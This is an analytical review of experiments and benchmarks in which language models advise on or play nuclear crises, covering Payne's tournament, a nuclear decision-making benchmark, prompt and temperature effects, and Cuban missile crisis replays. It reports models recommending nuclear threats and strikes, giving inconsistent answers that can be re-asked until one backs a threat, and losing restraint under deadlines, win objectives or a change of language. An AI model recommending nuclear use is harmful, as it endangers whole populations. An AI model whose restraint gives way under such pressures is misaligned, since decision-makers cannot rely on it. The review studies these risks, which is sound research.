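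In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay says Payne's abstract scenarios give limited insight into real escalation. He ran hundreds of simulations of more concrete wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030, and gave the model doctrine, historical cases and the results of human wargames. Nuclear use tended to begin when one side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, well before its survival was at stake, and it usually stayed limited. This pattern resembles the exception the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep in Korea in December 1950. Keay says tabletop exercises with people led him to similar conclusions, but he had given the model insights from such exercises, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than independent results would be.

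### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues had two specialists in international relations write 151 scenarios for a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that researchers put to many models to compare them. Seventy-six of the scenarios concern escalation, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advises and adding sentences that raise the stakes. They put each prompt to each of eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

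In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five courses: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, recommended a nuclear option least often, in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23 per cent. Almost all the nuclear recommendations were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent.

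The answers were unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek, the least consistent model, did so on 42 per cent. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat could often get it by asking the same question again. The results are therefore most worrying for decision support, where officials might use an answer without knowing how easily another run could have given a different one.

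Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, so consistency does not guarantee caution either.

Across all the models, the nuclear share varied widely with the country being advised, from 31 per cent for North Korea to about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine, since the models often considered a country's declared policies. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A model that recommends what each state's doctrine implies behaves much like the machine in the Brookings commentary, although China's doctrine favours restraint.

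### Why the benchmark looks milder

Much of the gap between 95 per cent and less than 2 per cent arises because Payne counted games with at least one nuclear action, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice independently had a 10 per cent chance of being at 450 or above, 96 per cent of games would include at least one such choice. Even at 1.9 per cent, Gemini's rate of nuclear use in the benchmark, about 45 per cent of games would include one.

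Differences in counting don't explain the whole gap between Payne's tournament and the benchmark. At least 268 of the roughly 650 choices in Payne's tournament, or 41 per cent, were nuclear signals, threats or strikes, while the highest share for any model in the benchmark was 23 per cent. The available options don't explain this, because nuclear options made up a smaller share of Payne's list (a third) than of the benchmark's (two-fifths).

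The benchmark has no opponent, score or last turn. Each question stands alone, so a model never has to respond to an enemy who has just escalated, and it never falls behind. The scenarios were also calmer than Payne's. Reviewers checked them for wording that might push a model towards a particular answer, whereas Payne told the model in several prompts that backing down would be disastrous.

The benchmark partly tests how much alarming language matters. In one version, the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased GPT-5.2's nuclear share by 4.2 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 8.3, but made no significant difference for five of the eight models. A few added sentences are much weaker than a whole scenario written around annihilation, but the small effect suggests that frightening words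 alone did not produce Payne's results, and the contest itself probably mattered more.

The rate at which models recommend nuclear use depends on the setting, so neither experiment gives a single true rate. Payne's games show what can happen when two models compete to win over many turns, and the benchmark shows how one model responds to a single prompt. An adviser in a real crisis would be in a situation between these two, facing an active opponent but no rule that rewards escalation with territory.

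### Putting restraint into a model

Developers and users can change how readily a model escalates, sometimes with very little effort. Elbaum and Panter ran a version of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and changed the model's settings and instructions. They scored each country's actions from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

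Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

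That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They tested one small model, with ten runs for each change, and they acknowledge that the game had no measure of whether a country achieved its aims. A model that always gave way would have scored very well, so a good score can't distinguish restraint from passivity. Users can also easily remove a request for de-escalation or add a request to win, and League and Dawson's third game suggests what might follow.

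Training affects a model more deeply than an instruction does, but its effect is also limited. Payne suspects that reinforcement learning from human feedback gave GPT-5.2 its preference for restraint, and that a deadline could override this preference without erasing it. Even when GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, it limited them to military targets and avoided population centres. Payne can't confirm the cause from outside OpenAI. Rivera's finding about GPT-4-Base also supports this explanation, but it covers only one model that lacked this training.

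The language of the prompt is a stranger source of restraint. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha on the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. Launching them would destroy its rival, Beta, and win the contest at once, with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran the prompt 30 times for each combination of model, situation and language (English, Japanese, French and Portuguese).

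Ruling out retaliation removed the usual calculated reason for not using nuclear weapons, and most models launched. GPT-5.2 did so in 93 to 100 per cent of runs whatever the language, even when Alpha was already winning. The Claude models often did not launch, especially in Japanese. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When Alpha was far ahead, its figures were 40 per cent in English and zero in Japanese, while those for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 53 and 13 per cent.

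The better test of restraint is the situation in which Alpha would lose unless it launched, because a model that declines to launch when it is already winning gives up almost nothing. In that situation, switching from English to Japanese barely changed Sonnet's launch rate, which fell from 97 to 90 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 90 to 43 per cent. In one of its Japanese answers, Opus wrote that a nation which chooses genocide to win does not deserve to win. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, accepted defeat in 90 per cent of runs even in English.

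Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately, using Sonnet in the situation where Alpha was far ahead. Given an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when instructed to reason in English and in 37 per cent when instructed to reason in Japanese. Changing only the prompt to Japanese had a much smaller effect. Touchent's explanation is that a model reasoning in Japanese draws on the language's rich vocabulary for the suffering the atomic bombs caused.

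The explanation is incomplete, because French also reduced Sonnet's launches to zero when Alpha was ahead, and French has no comparable history. No model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Sonnet did launch less often when it used moral language. In English, it launched in one of the 13 runs where it used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Because the model produced its reasons and its decision together, the moral terms may have influenced the decision or merely accompanied it.

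Language could also weaken restraint. Opus never launched in English when the sides were level, but did so in 30 per cent of Portuguese runs. When Alpha was ahead, Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate rose from 53 to 100 per cent in French and Portuguese. Instructing Sonnet to reason in English raised its rate from 40 to 93 per cent. These models evidently have some restraint, but a change that seems harmless can weaken or remove it.

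### Replays of the Cuban missile crisis

Replaying a crisis with a language model is the obvious way to test what a machine would have done in it, which is the question behind the Brookings commentary. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) reports 60 runs of a simplified Cuban missile crisis, in which a language model played both sides for up to four moves. Ninety-three per cent of the runs ended in de-escalation. The opening moves matched those of 1962 only about half the time, and the middle of the game varied more, but every run that lasted four moves ended peacefully. *From Script to Stage* (2025) describes a similar replay of the 13 days with GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, which the researchers judged by how closely it matched what the two governments did.

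These replays are only weak evidence against the claim that a machine would have attacked, because the models had almost certainly learned how the Cuban crisis ended. It is one of the most written-about events of the twentieth century, and a model can reach a peaceful end by repeating the history. League and Dawson saw the same problem in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 no matter what had happened earlier in the game. Scoring a replay by its agreement with history makes the problem worse, because it rewards a model for repeating what happened.

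League and Dawson propose starting from the exact historical record and changing it step by step until the model stops following it. For Cuba, a researcher could disguise the names, leave out the missiles in Turkey, or let the generals promise to destroy every missile instead of 90 per cent. If the model's advice changed sensibly with such facts, that would be much better evidence of judgement than another peaceful ending.

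A replay with a present-day model cannot reproduce the Brookings machine, because the model has also learned from decades of histories that praise Kennedy for ignoring the doctrine of his time.

### How far a language model resembles a calculator

The older argument assumed a machine that maximises a fixed objective and feels nothing, which is roughly what Wiener and Rapoport both had in mind. Language models do not fit this description well. They were trained on human writing, and their outputs in these experiments included unprompted moral objections, doubts about alarming intelligence reports, and choices to attack armies but spare cities.

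The models also reproduced human failings. In Payne's games they expressed concern about looking weak and mistook accidents for hostile acts, and GPT-5.2 repeatedly predicted more restraint than its opponent showed. A player that only calculated might have avoided some of these errors. Payne found no expression of horror at nuclear use in what the models wrote, and he thinks they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. But the officials in Pauly's wargames seldom expressed horror either.

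So the third premise is wrong if it means that a machine must lack everything that made people hold back. There is good support for the narrower claim that restraint a model shows in one setting may disappear when someone adds a deadline, gives it an objective or asks it to reason in another language. League and Dawson's result suggests that an order to win, which military users would be likely to give, can make a language model behave more like the calculator of the older argument.

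These experiments can't show whether people are any steadier than the models. Only models played Payne's game, so it offers no human rate for comparison, though a New York Post headline said that AI models were more willing to start a nuclear war than their "human counterparts", and AI Frontiers describes that headline as accurate. Few of the human teams in Schneider and colleagues' wargames launched a nuclear attack, but they had no score to maximise and no live opponent. In the more rigid game that RAND's mathematicians designed, people did use hydrogen bombs.

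The benchmark also has no human answers, and Jensen and colleagues want experts to supply some. Lamparth's comparison is still the closest to a fair test, though it did not include nuclear options. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) takes a promising approach by running several models through multi-round simulations designed for training people, and it notes that systematic comparisons with human decisions are still scarce.

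In the missing experiment, people and models would play the same crisis, with a way to end the game by agreement. Half of them would play with a score that rewards escalation and half without. League and Dawson estimate that testing the effects of objectives and menus on a single model would take only a few hundred runs. Testing people would cost far more, because it would probably need hundreds of players. Researchers would also have to repeat the model runs regularly, because developers have already replaced several of the models in these experiments with stronger ones, and Payne leaves open whether the patterns he found will persist in newer models.
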